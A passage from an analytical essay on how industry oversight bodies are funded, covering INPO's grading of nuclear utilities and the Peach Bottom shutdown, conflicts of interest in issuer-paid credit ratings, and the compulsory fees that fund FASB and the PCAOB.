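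Chief executives do learn how their utilities compare. Rees describes an annual meeting, closed to everyone else, at which INPO's president showed them the latest grades for each utility by name. The chief executive of a utility with a poor grade was therefore embarrassed in front of the people whose own plants it endangered. If a member doesn't respond to criticism, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the member's chief executive, then to its board of directors, and can finally suspend its membership.

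INPO is not independent of the industry. Its board consists mainly of chief executives whose plants it grades, although an advisory council of outsiders reviews its work. INPO is better protected from any single utility, because members pay by formula and cannot switch to a more lenient inspector, as a firm can under a client-pays arrangement. A more plausible danger is that the chief executives collectively prefer standards that none of them finds too burdensome.

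### What a utility would lose by leaving

Members get much more from INPO than a share in the industry's good reputation. They can use a private database of equipment failures and operating problems at other plants, and can ask for specialists to help with a particular fault. Jeff Place, an executive vice-president of INPO, told Camacho that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly 10 million dollars. At that cost, a reactor's dues pay for themselves if INPO prevents one such shutdown every eight or nine years. Place has an interest in showing that membership is worth the money, but his figure suggests that dues are small compared with what a badly run plant costs its owner.

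Insurance makes it much riskier for a utility to go without INPO's help. The utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company whose policyholders own it and bear each other's losses. NEIL therefore has good reason to find out which plants are badly run. In a letter to the NRC, Austin (1988), a senior executive at Philadelphia Electric, wrote that NEIL had asked the company, as a condition of insurance, to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors. Philadelphia Electric agreed in November 1984. INPO's grades now also affect members' insurance rates.

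INPO says it has never needed to suspend a member, but that suspension would limit a utility's ability to obtain insurance. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure against accident damage on their own sites, so a utility without that insurance could not lawfully operate as before. Membership therefore provides an unusually strong selective benefit, because a utility that left INPO could lose the use of a plant worth billions, far more than the logo and training a chemical company lost by leaving Responsible Care.

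The NRC backs up this system with its power to order a plant to shut. It also gives INPO's work some official standing by using operating data that INPO collects and by accepting the training programmes that an INPO-supported board accredits. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the utility to report it to the NRC. If the utility doesn't, INPO makes sure that the NRC finds out.

### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

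Philadelphia Electric was a paid-up member of INPO but did not follow its instructions, which made it a laggard rather than a free rider in Lenox's terms. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the history of the utility's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the January 1988 letter that Austin forwarded to the NRC. Pate had addressed the letter to a committee of the utility's directors.

INPO's inspectors found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the two top executives. The inspectors returned early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate found the executives so defensive that he wrote to the chief executive separately. In April 1986 he met with the chief executive about an error in handling the reactor's control rods. The plant's grade improved to a 4 in October 1986.

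The regulator was pressing the company too. In June 1986 the NRC fined it $200,000 over a series of operators' errors, and in November the agency's chairman met privately with the chief executive. Late that year the company hired six engineers from General Electric and put them on the control-room shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to management about what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

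INPO had identified the underlying weaknesses more than two years before the shutdown, but neither shame nor the insurance link got management to fix them while the plant was still running. NEIL was entitled to INPO's evaluations throughout, including the one with the lowest grade, yet Pate's chronology lists no action by the insurer.

The shutdown gave INPO more leverage. At the chief executive's request, it assembled five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting them, and Pate warned a committee of its directors that the improvements probably wouldn't last, because nothing fundamental had changed at headquarters. INPO's inspectors returned in September and rated the plant 5 again. When they presented their findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these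 problems when he had just reorganised.

In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate insisted. At least one person interviewed said that on one occasion everyone in the control room had been asleep, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights there.

Pate's letter of January 1988 called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs while nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held to account, and said that one outsider at the top would not be enough. He also asked the company to pass the letter to NEIL, the other utilities that co-owned the plant and the heads of the NRC. These recipients could act against the executives, who had ignored his criticism for three years.

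On 29 January Austin told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility, but he maintained that the letter raised no new substantive issues. By September the company had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, and the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) was addressing its complaints to him. That month the NRC (1988) confirmed that its penalty against the company was the largest it had ever imposed on a utility.

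INPO's letter probably helped bring about the change in top management, but it is hard to say how much. When Pate wrote it, the plant had been idle for nine months, and the NRC, which had the power to keep it closed, had already rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant. INPO's most useful contribution was its diagnosis that the problems came from headquarters. The executives denied this, but INPO could tell the directors so with the authority of people who ran reactors themselves.

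### What happened to plant performance

In the early 1980s a typical American plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median output was above 91 per cent of that maximum, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' radiation doses and industrial accidents had both fallen by a factor of seven. The latest median output, measured slightly differently, is above 93 per cent. These are INPO's own figures, but automatic shutdowns and electricity output are hard to misreport.

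It is unclear how much of this INPO caused. Every operator joined, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. Over the same years, the NRC was inspecting the same plants, and companies were learning to run a technology that had been new. Owners also closed their worst plants, which raised the average. Camacho reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's influence in 1998 and found that its safety work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That finding depends on the model's assumptions about what would have happened without INPO.

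Failures of main generators that disrupted production doubled between 1999 and 2003. INPO began sending specialist teams to look at generators in 2004 and suspended the visits once performance had improved. This suggests that the visits helped, but results often improve after an unusually bad spell anyway. More recently, emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record low years, and INPO concedes that its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level is proving difficult.

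### Competition, secrecy and newcomers

INPO's founders had an advantage that most industries lack, because American utilities in 1979 mostly served separate territories. A utility with a safer plant did not take customers from utilities in other states. That left free riding as the main obstacle to funding INPO, and there were few enough operators to notice if one did not pay, as in Olson's smaller groups. State regulators also set most utilities' prices based on their costs, so a utility could generally expect its customers to cover the dues.

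Liberalisation later made some utilities compete to sell power. INPO reported in 2007 that members still agreed they needed to share operating information, and it repeated this in the NRC report of 2026. Members keep cost and power-market data to themselves. INPO reports that it now shares less with operators abroad, but the cause is American export controls. This is INPO's own account, though its full membership and steady income support it.

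Even so, competition in electricity puts little strain on this kind of cooperation. Buyers on a power market don't choose between reactors by their safety records, so a utility loses little by helping a competitor avoid an accident. The competitor may run for more hours and push the market price down slightly, but the helper has also protected its own plant from the public's reaction to an accident. Cooperation would be harder in industries where companies win customers by being safer. Electricity companies may find it easier to copy the model for another danger they share, as Public Utilities Fortnightly's *We Need an INPO for Wildfires* (2025) proposes.

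Secrecy also limits the model. INPO shares its grades privately with people who can act on them, which may well make the grades more honest. But people living near Peach Bottom could not learn from INPO in January 1986 that their plant had the worst possible grade. A body set up to persuade the public that products are safe could hardly work this way, because outsiders would have to take its word that its inspections were strict.

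INPO may not keep the whole industry as new companies enter it. Dozens of companies hope to build new kinds of reactor, and Camacho found that only one of the nine in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others may join, and INPO was already working with 11 reactor vendors and had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more companies. But the start-ups have no existing plants to lose, and INPO designed its methods for large conventional reactors. An adviser to one start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know what oversight the NRC would create for very small commercial reactors.

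The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. At Peach Bottom, INPO made little progress with stubborn managers until the NRC had shut the plant.

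## Credit ratings: how the bill moved from investors to the rated companies

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a bond in full and on time. At first the users of ratings paid for them, just as 18 chemical manufacturers pay to have their distributors inspected. In 1909 John Moody published a book that graded most of the listed American railroad bonds. Investors bought the book, and the railroads paid nothing. Moody had no reason to flatter a railroad, because his income depended on investors finding the next edition worth buying.

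Public information could explain most of Moody's grades, and no regulation depended on them. Even so, Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2023), in *The Value of Ratings*, found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its market price implied, its yield rose, meaning that investors wanted a higher return for holding it. An investor who had never bought Moody's rating manual could see the price fall and conclude that the bond was riskier. Anyone could also borrow a copy. Publishers of rating manuals therefore had trouble preventing people who hadn't paid from benefiting long before photocopiers existed.

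### Why the agencies started charging issuers

Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. The ratings industry calls this client-pays arrangement "issuer-pays". White (2010), in *Markets*, lists several possible causes of the change and treats none of them as established. One is the popular explanation that photocopiers ruined the old business of selling ratings manuals to investors, because one subscriber could now copy the manual for everyone else.

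Cheap photocopying was spreading at about the time rating agencies began charging the companies they rated. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) says only that photocopying "arguably" led to the switch. It can't have made charging investors impossible overnight, because S&P faced the same copying and kept charging them for four years after Moody's switched.

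White also points to the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970, which frightened bond investors and gave sound companies more reason to pay someone to vouch for them. This fits the date of Moody's decision well, although frightened investors should also have been more willing to buy manuals. Regulation is another possible cause. Since the 1930s American regulators had used ratings to restrict which bonds banks could hold, so a company that wanted banks as lenders needed a good rating. That explains why issuers were willing to pay, but not why the agencies took more than thirty years to ask them. White adds that a rating agency, like a newspaper, serves two groups and can charge either, so a fairly small change might have been enough to move the bill from investors to issuers.

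Free riding probably contributed to the change, but it is hard to say how much. If copying was the main cause, a certification body in another industry might solve its free-rider problem simply by charging the firms it certifies. But if issuers paid largely because the law had made a good rating valuable, a certification body without such a law behind it might find few customers.

### What the issuer buys

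A good credit rating saves a company money by lowering the interest rate it pays. On a 50 million dollar bond, a reduction of a tenth of a percentage point saves 50,000 dollars a year. Because each rating applies to a single company, the company gains nothing by waiting for its competitors to pay. Investors who read the rating for free also stop being a problem, because a good rating is worth more to the company when more investors see it.

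The problem with charging issuers is that they want high grades whether or not they deserve them, and can take their business to another agency. Investors who pay generally want to hear bad news, as the chemical manufacturers did, but their motives are also mixed. A bank or insurer that is allowed to hold only highly rated bonds could welcome a generous grade on a bond that pays more interest.

### Standard and Poor's before and after the switch

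For about four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors, so researchers can compare the ratings the two agencies gave the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares them for corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher until S&P also began charging issuers. S&P's ratings then rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. A change in the economy or in the borrowing companies should have affected both agencies' ratings, so it does not easily explain why the gap closed.

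S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered yields by roughly 0.1 percentage points. The average issuer saved 51,000 dollars a year in 1974, equivalent to over 222,000 dollars in 2010. Ratings rose only on bonds where S&P had more reason to please the issuer, either because it expected a higher fee or because the bond's credit quality was lower and the issuer had more to gain.

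Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, instead interprets the rise in S&P's grades as a result of the agency learning more about the companies. A company that hires an agency has a reason to show it information that the public doesn't have. Bonsall found that agencies charging issuers became more accurate and more timely at predicting default, relative to agencies charging investors.

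The two explanations are hard to separate. Inside information may affect ratings most at weak companies, so the larger rise for low-quality bonds fits both. The link with expected fees fits Jiang and colleagues' account better, unless companies that paid more also disclosed more. S&P may well have become both better informed and more generous. The comparison covers only one switch, in a market for ordinary corporate bonds that the agencies already knew well.

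### Shopping for a good grade

A company can get a flattering grade for its bond even if every agency is honest. Suppose the bond is bad, and each agency mistakes a bad bond for a good one 20 per cent of the time. With one agency, the company has a 20 per cent chance of a good grade. With two agencies that make their mistakes independently, the company can ask both for an opinion, then pay for and publish only the better one. Both agencies spot the problem 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so the bond gets a good grade the other 36 per cent of the time. With three agencies, the chance rises to 49 per cent.

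This is ratings shopping. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) models it along with two other conflicts, which are that agencies may understate risk to win business and that some investors take published grades at face value. Unlike careful investors, these trusting investors wouldn't wonder why a bond has only one grade. In the model, shopping makes two competing agencies less efficient than a monopoly, even if competition does not change how honestly they rate.

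In an earlier version of the paper, Bolton and colleagues proposed that issuers pay before they see the grade and that the law require disclosure of every grade an agency produces. In the example with two agencies, investors would then see two good grades for a bad bond only 4 per cent of the time. In another 32 per cent of cases they would see one good and one bad grade, which would at least warn them. An agency paid in advance also collects its fee whatever it concludes, although it may still hope that a satisfied issuer will come back next year.

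### When a rater's reputation is enough

The agencies' usual defence is that investors would stop trusting an agency that sold good grades, making its ratings worthless to issuers too, so no single fee would justify the risk. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out this argument but also cites evidence, including Jiang and colleagues' results, that who pays affects the grades.

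Whether reputation is enough to keep an agency honest depends on how likely investors are to catch it and how much it would then lose. Suppose an agency can earn 1 million dollars by giving a bad bond a good grade. If the bond defaults, investors will realise what happened and the agency will lose 6 million in future profits. With a 50 per cent chance of default, the expected loss is 3 million, so the agency does better by being honest. In a boom, when even weak borrowers can usually repay for a while, the chance might be 10 per cent. The expected loss is then 0.6 million, less than the 1 million the agency earns from the good grade.

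Bolton and colleagues find that agencies are more prone to inflate ratings when they expect to lose less from a damaged reputation or when more investors trust ratings. Issuers will pay more for a good rating if more investors trust it. Both conditions are more likely in a boom, so reputation restrains agencies least when investors are lending most freely.

The defence also covers only one fee at a time, whereas an agency can relax its standards across a whole new line of business. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies rated large numbers of securities backed by pools of mortgages and other loans. Research reviewed by Kashyap and Kovrijnykh found that the agencies made most of their mistakes on these products, while their ratings of corporate bonds, where they had far more experience, did not suffer in the same way. According to *Credit Rating Inflation (2025)*, S&P and Moody's later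 settled with the United States government over inflated ratings for mortgage-backed securities.

Competition can weaken an agency's incentive to protect its reputation, because it reduces the future profits the agency would lose if its reputation suffered. Fitch, the third large agency, grew through mergers after 1997 and by 2007 was rating around a quarter of the bonds in a typical industry. Becker and Milbourn, in a study described by Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, found that ratings were generally higher and predicted defaults less well in the industries where Fitch had gained the most market share. An industry that wants several certifiers to compete, so that none can overcharge, may therefore get less careful work from all of them.

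### Kashyap and Kovrijnykh on who should order the rating

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model concerns how much effort a rating agency makes, so it applies even to an agency that never lies. A company needs investors to fund a project, and nobody, including the company, knows whether the project is good. An agency can investigate, but outsiders can't see how hard it works. If it makes effort e, its grade is right with probability ½ + e, so the grade of an agency that makes no effort is no more accurate than a coin toss. Investors fund the project after a high grade and normally refuse after a low one.

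An agency paid a flat fee would do no work, so its pay must depend on how well its grade matches the project's outcome. The best scheme pays nothing if a project fails after receiving a high grade. Real agencies don't have such contracts, but Kashyap and Kovrijnykh use them to represent reputation, because an agency with a good record can charge more later.

The agency works harder when it stands to earn more, so accuracy depends on how much the party ordering the rating is willing to pay. In the paper's numerical example, a project costs 1 and returns 1.8 if it succeeds. Good projects succeed 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 30 per cent, so a good project gains 0.62 on average and a bad one loses 0.46. An effort level of e costs the agency 1.5e⁴. If half of all projects are good, an unrated project gains 0.08 on average, so investors would fund it. The company will therefore refuse any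 fee that leaves it with less than 0.08.

Solving the model with these values gives the following results.

| Who orders the rating | Chance that the grade is right |
|---|---|
| A public planner | 79% |
| Investors, if only buyers can see the grade | 76% |
| The company, from a single agency | 72% |
| The company, from one of several competing agencies | 66% |

If the planner could see how hard the agency worked, accuracy would be 95 per cent. In this example, hidden effort reduces accuracy more than the choice of whether investors or the company pays. The planner gets the best realistic result by letting the agency keep the whole gain from the project. Investors will pay more for a rating than the company would, because they don't care how well the company would do without one. But they can't pass on unlimited fees, because the company can always borrow from someone who doesn't ask for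 a rating.

Competing agencies cut their fees to win the company's business, and then do less work. This leaves the company better off but makes the total gain smaller. The problem doesn't arise when the planner orders the rating, because the planner wants the most accurate agency and an agency can't win the work by charging less.

If fewer than about 43 per cent of projects are good, ratings are equally accurate whoever orders them. An average unrated project then loses money, so nobody would fund it. Because the company can't raise money without a rating, it will pay as much for one as the planner would. Who pays does affect accuracy when more projects are good, because a company can then raise money without a rating, on the market's general confidence.

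User-pays also has a drawback: investors buy too many ratings. If nine projects in ten are good, society does best by funding them all without paying to investigate them. Investors will order ratings anyway, because if none of them did, one could gain by secretly buying a cheap rating and avoiding projects with low grades. So user-pays produces more accurate ratings, but not always a better result overall.

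The model also assumes that investors who don't pay can't see the grade. If the grade leaks, each investor waits for someone else to buy it, and nobody does. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, similarly conclude that user-pays is efficient if it overcomes free riding and otherwise produces too few ratings. Kashyap and Kovrijnykh leave out ratings shopping, which would probably make issuer-pays look worse. They also leave out the confidential information that Bonsall thinks makes issuer-pays better.

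Changing who pays might not make rating agencies much quicker to correct their mistakes. The agencies were slow to downgrade Enron, the energy company whose collapse also helped bring about a levy for accounting oversight. Some evidence suggests that charging issuers contributes to such delays, since Moody's reacted to bad news more slowly than Rapid Ratings, a small agency funded by investors' subscriptions. But Kashyap and Kovrijnykh show that even the best payment scheme causes some delay. A large reward for correcting a mistaken rating would make the agency less careful about the initial rating, so the scheme keeps that reward low.

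### The proposal for an assignment board

Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's planner resembles a board that Senator Al Franken proposed in an amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled American financial regulation after the financial crisis. The board would have chosen which agency first rated each structured finance product, a security backed by a pool of loans. The issuer would still have paid, so free riding would not have returned. But the agency would have had much less reason to please an issuer that could neither hire nor drop it.

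Assignment alone would not have made the agencies careful. An agency sure of its share of the work could collect its fees and do very little, like the agency with a flat fee in the model. To prevent this, a board would have to send more work to the agencies with the best records. The board might need years to identify them, because bonds can take that long to default. In a later experiment with assigned auditors in Gujarat, India, a second team could check the auditors' work much sooner by retaking the pollution readings.

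The final act left out the board and told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, to study the idea. The SEC was then to set up an assignment system by rule, as it judged necessary or appropriate. SEC staff wrote the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), and the commissioners took no position on it. A summary by the law firm Orrick lists three options the staff considered: an assignment system, changes to an existing rule on conflicts of interest, and other ways of paying agencies for accuracy. The staff chose none of them and recommended a roundtable.

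The existing rule requires an issuer to give other agencies the same information it gives the agency it hired, so that they can publish their own ratings. Those ratings could expose an inflated one, but nobody has to pay for them, so the free-rider problem returns.

The SEC held its roundtable on 14 May 2013 and has not set up an assignment system since. Issuer-pays remains the "overwhelming majority model", according to Egan-Jones (2026), a small American agency that says investors provide most of its business. Egan-Jones cites SEC figures showing that S&P issued 50 per cent of all ratings and Moody's 31.7 per cent. It puts its own share at 0.67 per cent of the market by value. The user-pays model has therefore continued despite photocopiers and the internet, but only on a very small scale.

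Egan-Jones has an obvious interest in praising its own model, and charging investors doesn't guarantee good work. In August 2026 the SEC refused to recognise its grades for government bonds and asset-backed securities, ruling that the company's application contained inaccurate information about its asset-backed business (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS*).

An SEC rule is also meant to stop agencies from depending too heavily on any one client. An agency may not issue or maintain a rating requested by a client that provided 10 per cent or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. In March 2026 the SEC refused to exempt Egan-Jones from this rule after a client asked for an unexpectedly large number of ratings. An agency funded entirely by client fees needs at least eleven clients to keep each one below 10 per cent, so an agency whose only clients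 were the four firms in the earlier example could never comply.

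## Accounting standards and audit oversight: from voluntary gifts to a compulsory fee

Anyone who uses a credit rating also relies indirectly on the borrower's accounts, which are hard to compare unless companies prepare them under the same rules. In the United States, a private body called the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) has written those rules since 1973. For its first three decades, it was funded by gifts and sales of its publications. A 2002 law replaced the gifts with a compulsory fee on listed companies. The fee also pays for a second body that inspects auditors.

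### Who benefits from an accounting rule

Suppose two companies each earn 100 million dollars before paying their managers. The first pays them 20 million in cash and reports a profit of 80 million. The second pays them in stock options worth 20 million, which let them buy its shares later at today's price. If no rule makes the second company count the options as an expense, it reports a profit of 100 million and looks more profitable. A rule that treats both kinds of pay alike lets investors see that the companies did equally well.

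Such a rule is a public good for investors, who can read the published accounts without helping to pay for the rule. Companies gain too, because investors who trust the figures will lend and buy shares on better terms. The benefit is inclusive in Olson's sense, since each company that adopts the rules makes everyone else's accounts easier to compare. But a company that pays in options would look worse under the rule in the example, so it may oppose that rule even if it values common standards in general.

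FASB could at least sell copies of its rules, which accountants and auditors needed because the SEC treated the rules as authoritative from the start. In 2001, publications brought in $14.74 million and gifts $6.6 million (Cheney 2003, *No more donations*). The five largest audit firms gave more than half of the gifts, while investors gave "just a pittance", according to the SEC Historical Society. Olson would have expected little from investors because, with millions of members, they are one of his latent groups.

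Cheney points out that a donor unhappy with a standard could threaten to stop giving. Gifts were also unreliable. They fell to $5.3 million in 2002, partly because Arthur Andersen, one of the five big audit firms and a main donor, collapsed after the failure of its client Enron. The accountants' professional institute also skipped its usual donation of $2 per member. FASB's parent, the Financial Accounting Foundation, had to take $3.75 million from its reserves that year, when the Enron scandal had made better accounting rules urgent.

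### Enron and the international board

In early 2001 the new International Accounting Standards Board, which writes rules for use in many countries, was raising money from large companies. Paul Volcker, a former Federal Reserve chairman who chaired the board's trustees, asked Enron, among others, for a donation. After Enron collapsed, the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002) reprinted an email about the request.

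On 23 February 2001, David Duncan, who led Andersen's audit of Enron, emailed colleagues at Andersen about a request for a donation from Enron. He had recently asked Enron to consider giving money for FASB, at the request of another Andersen partner. Rick Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had since called to say that Volcker had asked for 100,000 dollars a year for five years for FASB's international equivalent. Duncan thought Causey was inclined to agree, "given Enron's desire to increase their exposure and influence in rulemaking broadly", but Causey wanted to know whether the money would bring any formal or informal access, such as meetings with the trustees.

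Those meetings could have been valuable because the trustees oversaw the board, raised its money and appointed its members, as Volcker told Congress in *Statement of Paul A. Volcker* (2001). Enron also had a large financial stake in how stock options were accounted for. According to the sponsors of a Senate stock-option bill, it claimed almost 600 million dollars of tax deductions for options between 1996 and 2000 but never reported the options as an expense. Expensing them would have cut its reported income by a third.

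The email shows what Enron hoped to get, but not that anyone offered it. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* reported a Senate committee chairman's claim that Enron had sought influence in return for its pledge. That claim goes further than the email, in which Causey asks about access but doesn't make it a condition. In any case, Enron had little chance to use any influence. Volcker told senators that the company had agreed to half the sum and suggested he send an invoice, but had never paid (Senate Banking Committee, *Accounting Reform and Investor Protection*, 2003).

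Andersen's part is at least as awkward, because it was asking its own audit client to fund the body that set the rules it applied in its audits. Enron could reasonably have concluded that its auditor and the rule-makers were close.

Volcker doubted that individual donors mattered much, because there were so many of them. The only pressure he had felt as chairman had come through politics. FASB's experience in the 1990s supports him. When it tried to make companies count options as an expense, companies and audit firms fought so hard that it settled for a footnote in the accounts. Senator Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the committee, observed that interests that could not move FASB asked Congress to press it instead. Ending gifts would not stop them from lobbying Congress in this way.

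Sarbanes nevertheless disliked seeing FASB go round with a "tin cup" and suggested an automatic levy. Sir David Tweedie, the international board's chairman, described how Britain had funded the national board he used to run. The government, the accountants' institutes and the City of London, the country's financial centre, each paid a third. The City's share included a small levy on stock exchange listing fees. Tweedie had clashed repeatedly with the finance minister, Gordon Brown, but said the government had never threatened to withdraw its money.

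### How the compulsory fee works

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on 30 July 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Section 109 of the Act funds both the PCAOB and FASB through annual "accounting support fees". FASB could not continue to rely on gifts, because the SEC's *Commission Statement of Policy Reaffirming the Status of the FASB* (2003) lists funding under section 109 among the conditions a standard setter must meet before the SEC can recognise its rules.

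The PCAOB draws up its own budget, and the SEC must approve both the budget and the fee. FASB's parent foundation prepares FASB's budget, and the SEC reviews it each year before deciding whether the fee complies with the Act.

According to the PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a company generally owes a share of the fee if its stock was worth more than $75 million on average over the previous calendar year. Investment funds are a separate class of payer, and brokers and dealers also help fund the PCAOB.

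Under the Act, each company's share of the fee equals its average market value divided by the combined average market value of all the companies that owe it, according to Justia's *Section 7219*. One reason for charging by size, according to the SEC's *PCAOB Rulemaking*, is that larger companies tend to need more complex audits.

For 2026, companies and funds owe the PCAOB 280.3 million dollars, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. CFO Dive (2026) reports that FASB's fee fell 11 per cent from 32.8 million dollars, which makes it about 29.2 million. If all the payers had a combined market value of 60 trillion dollars, a round figure chosen for illustration, a company would pay 4.67 dollars to the PCAOB and 49 cents to FASB for each million dollars of its market value. The table shows the bills for a very large company and a small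 one.

| Company's market value | Share of the total | PCAOB fee | FASB fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion dollars | 5% | 14.0 million dollars | 1.46 million dollars |
| 300 million dollars | 0.0005% | 1,400 dollars | 146 dollars |

If the total were 50 trillion, each bill would be a fifth higher. The calculation also treats funds like any other payer, although the rules put them in a separate class.

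Most of the money therefore comes from the largest companies. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes Oxley hit* reports that when the PCAOB sent its early bills to more than 8,500 companies, the largest 1,000 owed 87 per cent of the total, while just under two-thirds of the companies owed 1,000 dollars or less. Olson expected large members to pay most of a shared cost, and here the law requires them to.

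While a company's share of the fee is past due, no registered audit firm may sign an unqualified opinion (one that approves the accounts without reservation) on its accounts. Hamilton (2011), in *CAQ Asks PCAOB Not to Change Funding*, describes a narrow exception for a company that must file with the SEC quickly to keep its access to the capital markets. Non-payment also violates the law, and the PCAOB may report it to the SEC, according to the PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*.

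The standards are still a public good, and investors still read accounts for free. But a listed company now can't refuse to pay without risking the audit opinion it needs, much as a reactor owner can't leave INPO without risking its insurance. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) propose applying the same idea to AI.

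Investors, who gave little when giving was voluntary, now also contribute indirectly. The fee comes out of company funds, so shareholders bear it roughly in proportion to the value of their holdings. Lenders, who also use the accounts, pay nothing directly, and neither do companies below the threshold.

### Companies still choose their own auditors

The accounting support fee pays for writing the rules and inspecting the auditors, but not for the audits themselves. Each company still hires and pays its own audit firm, which creates much the same conflict of interest as when an issuer pays for its own credit rating.

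Volcker told the senators that this arrangement was arguably a conflict in itself, though he did not know what other system the country could have. He also worried that companies might push audit fees so low that the work suffered. Tweedie thought the main question was who appoints the auditor. The board of directors normally did, and he wondered whether boards had too much power to dismiss an auditor they disliked.

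The PCAOB counters this conflict but does not remove it. Its inspectors do not depend on the audited company for their next contract. An audit firm that resents an inspection can't cut off the PCAOB's funding, because most of the money comes from companies, and audit firms pay only registration and annual fees. Those companies may prefer lenient inspections if strict ones make audits more expensive, but a company can't lower its own fee by complaining.

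If the $300 million company in the table pays its auditor $1 million, it pays that auditor about 700 times as much as it pays the PCAOB. Compulsory funding has made the inspectors independent of the firms they inspect, but auditors whom companies choose and can replace still do nearly all the checking.

### A global standard setter without the power to tax

The foundation whose trustees Volcker chaired is now called the IFRS Foundation, after the International Financial Reporting Standards its board issues. It has no power to tax the companies that use the standards. In its first years it needed about $15 million a year, and the trustees wrote to roughly 300 of the world's largest companies to ask for it. By February 2002 almost 150 had contributed, and the trustees were approaching another 150. The major accounting firms paid about a third of the cost. More than 30 central banks and international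 institutions together gave over $1 million.

About half of the companies the trustees first approached had not contributed, and most users of the standards would never be asked to. The European Union was preparing to require some 7,000 listed companies to follow the standards from 2005. Even if every corporate donor had been among them, about 98 per cent of the 7,000 would have been using the standards without contributing.

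The trustees had hoped that publication sales would eventually support the work, as they had supported FASB. But the European Union objected that it could not require companies to follow a rule and then make them pay to read it. Writing the standards into law thus greatly increased the number of companies using them but made them harder to sell. The foundation was still negotiating what copyright it could keep when Volcker gave evidence.

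He had considered a charge on stock exchange listings, but neither the exchanges nor the listed companies were enthusiastic. He also thought a fair charge would have to apply across most of the world. Countries face their own free-rider problem, since a country that taxed its companies to fund the international board would be paying for rules that other countries could use for free.

The board's funding was weak, but it came from enough sources to give the board some independence. About a third of the money came from the United States, a third from Europe and the rest from Japan, Latin America and elsewhere. The gift requested from Enron would have covered less than 1 per cent of the yearly budget, so the board could easily manage without it. Tweedie argued that a campaign against a standard in one country could damage an international board much less than a national one. But the European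 Union could still reject a standard, and the accounting firms, which gave a third of the money, would have been hard to replace.

### Costs, and control of the budget

Companies that must pay can't withdraw their money from a wasteful standard setter, and they have little reason to complain. FASB collected $42.9 million from 8,706 companies in 2024, an average of about $4,900 each, and a company could easily spend more than that contesting the budget. FASB's chairman earned $1.3 million that year, according to ProPublica, and its parent foundation took in $12.9 million more than it spent.

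FASB's fee has since fallen by about a third, but this is weak evidence that its costs are under control. The fee covers only part of FASB's budget, so it can fall even if spending doesn't. The 2026 budget is $55.3 million, only slightly below the previous year's budget of just over $56 million.

The parent foundation had net assets of 121.4 million dollars in 2024, equal to about 20 months of its spending. In 2003 one of its executives told Cheney that reserves should ideally cover a year. Although net assets are not all spare cash, this amount would help FASB withstand a hostile budget decision. It also weakens the argument that companies need to pay more.

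A compulsory fee can also drive out gifts to other bodies. The same foundation runs a board that sets accounting standards for state and local governments, but the 2002 Act did not fund that board. An article on the *Financial Accounting Foundation* predicted that companies would give the board very little once they had to pay fees for FASB and the PCAOB. The board now has its own support fee.

A more serious objection, raised by the PCAOB's recent history, is that whoever approves the budget gains power over the inspectors. The PCAOB's 2026 budget is 362.1 million dollars, 9.4 per cent less than in 2025. Its total fee, including the part brokers and dealers pay, fell from 375.9 million dollars to 306 million. It expects to have 817 staff at the end of 2026, 47 fewer than a year earlier. It also cut its chair's salary by 52 per cent and other board members' salaries by 42 per cent.

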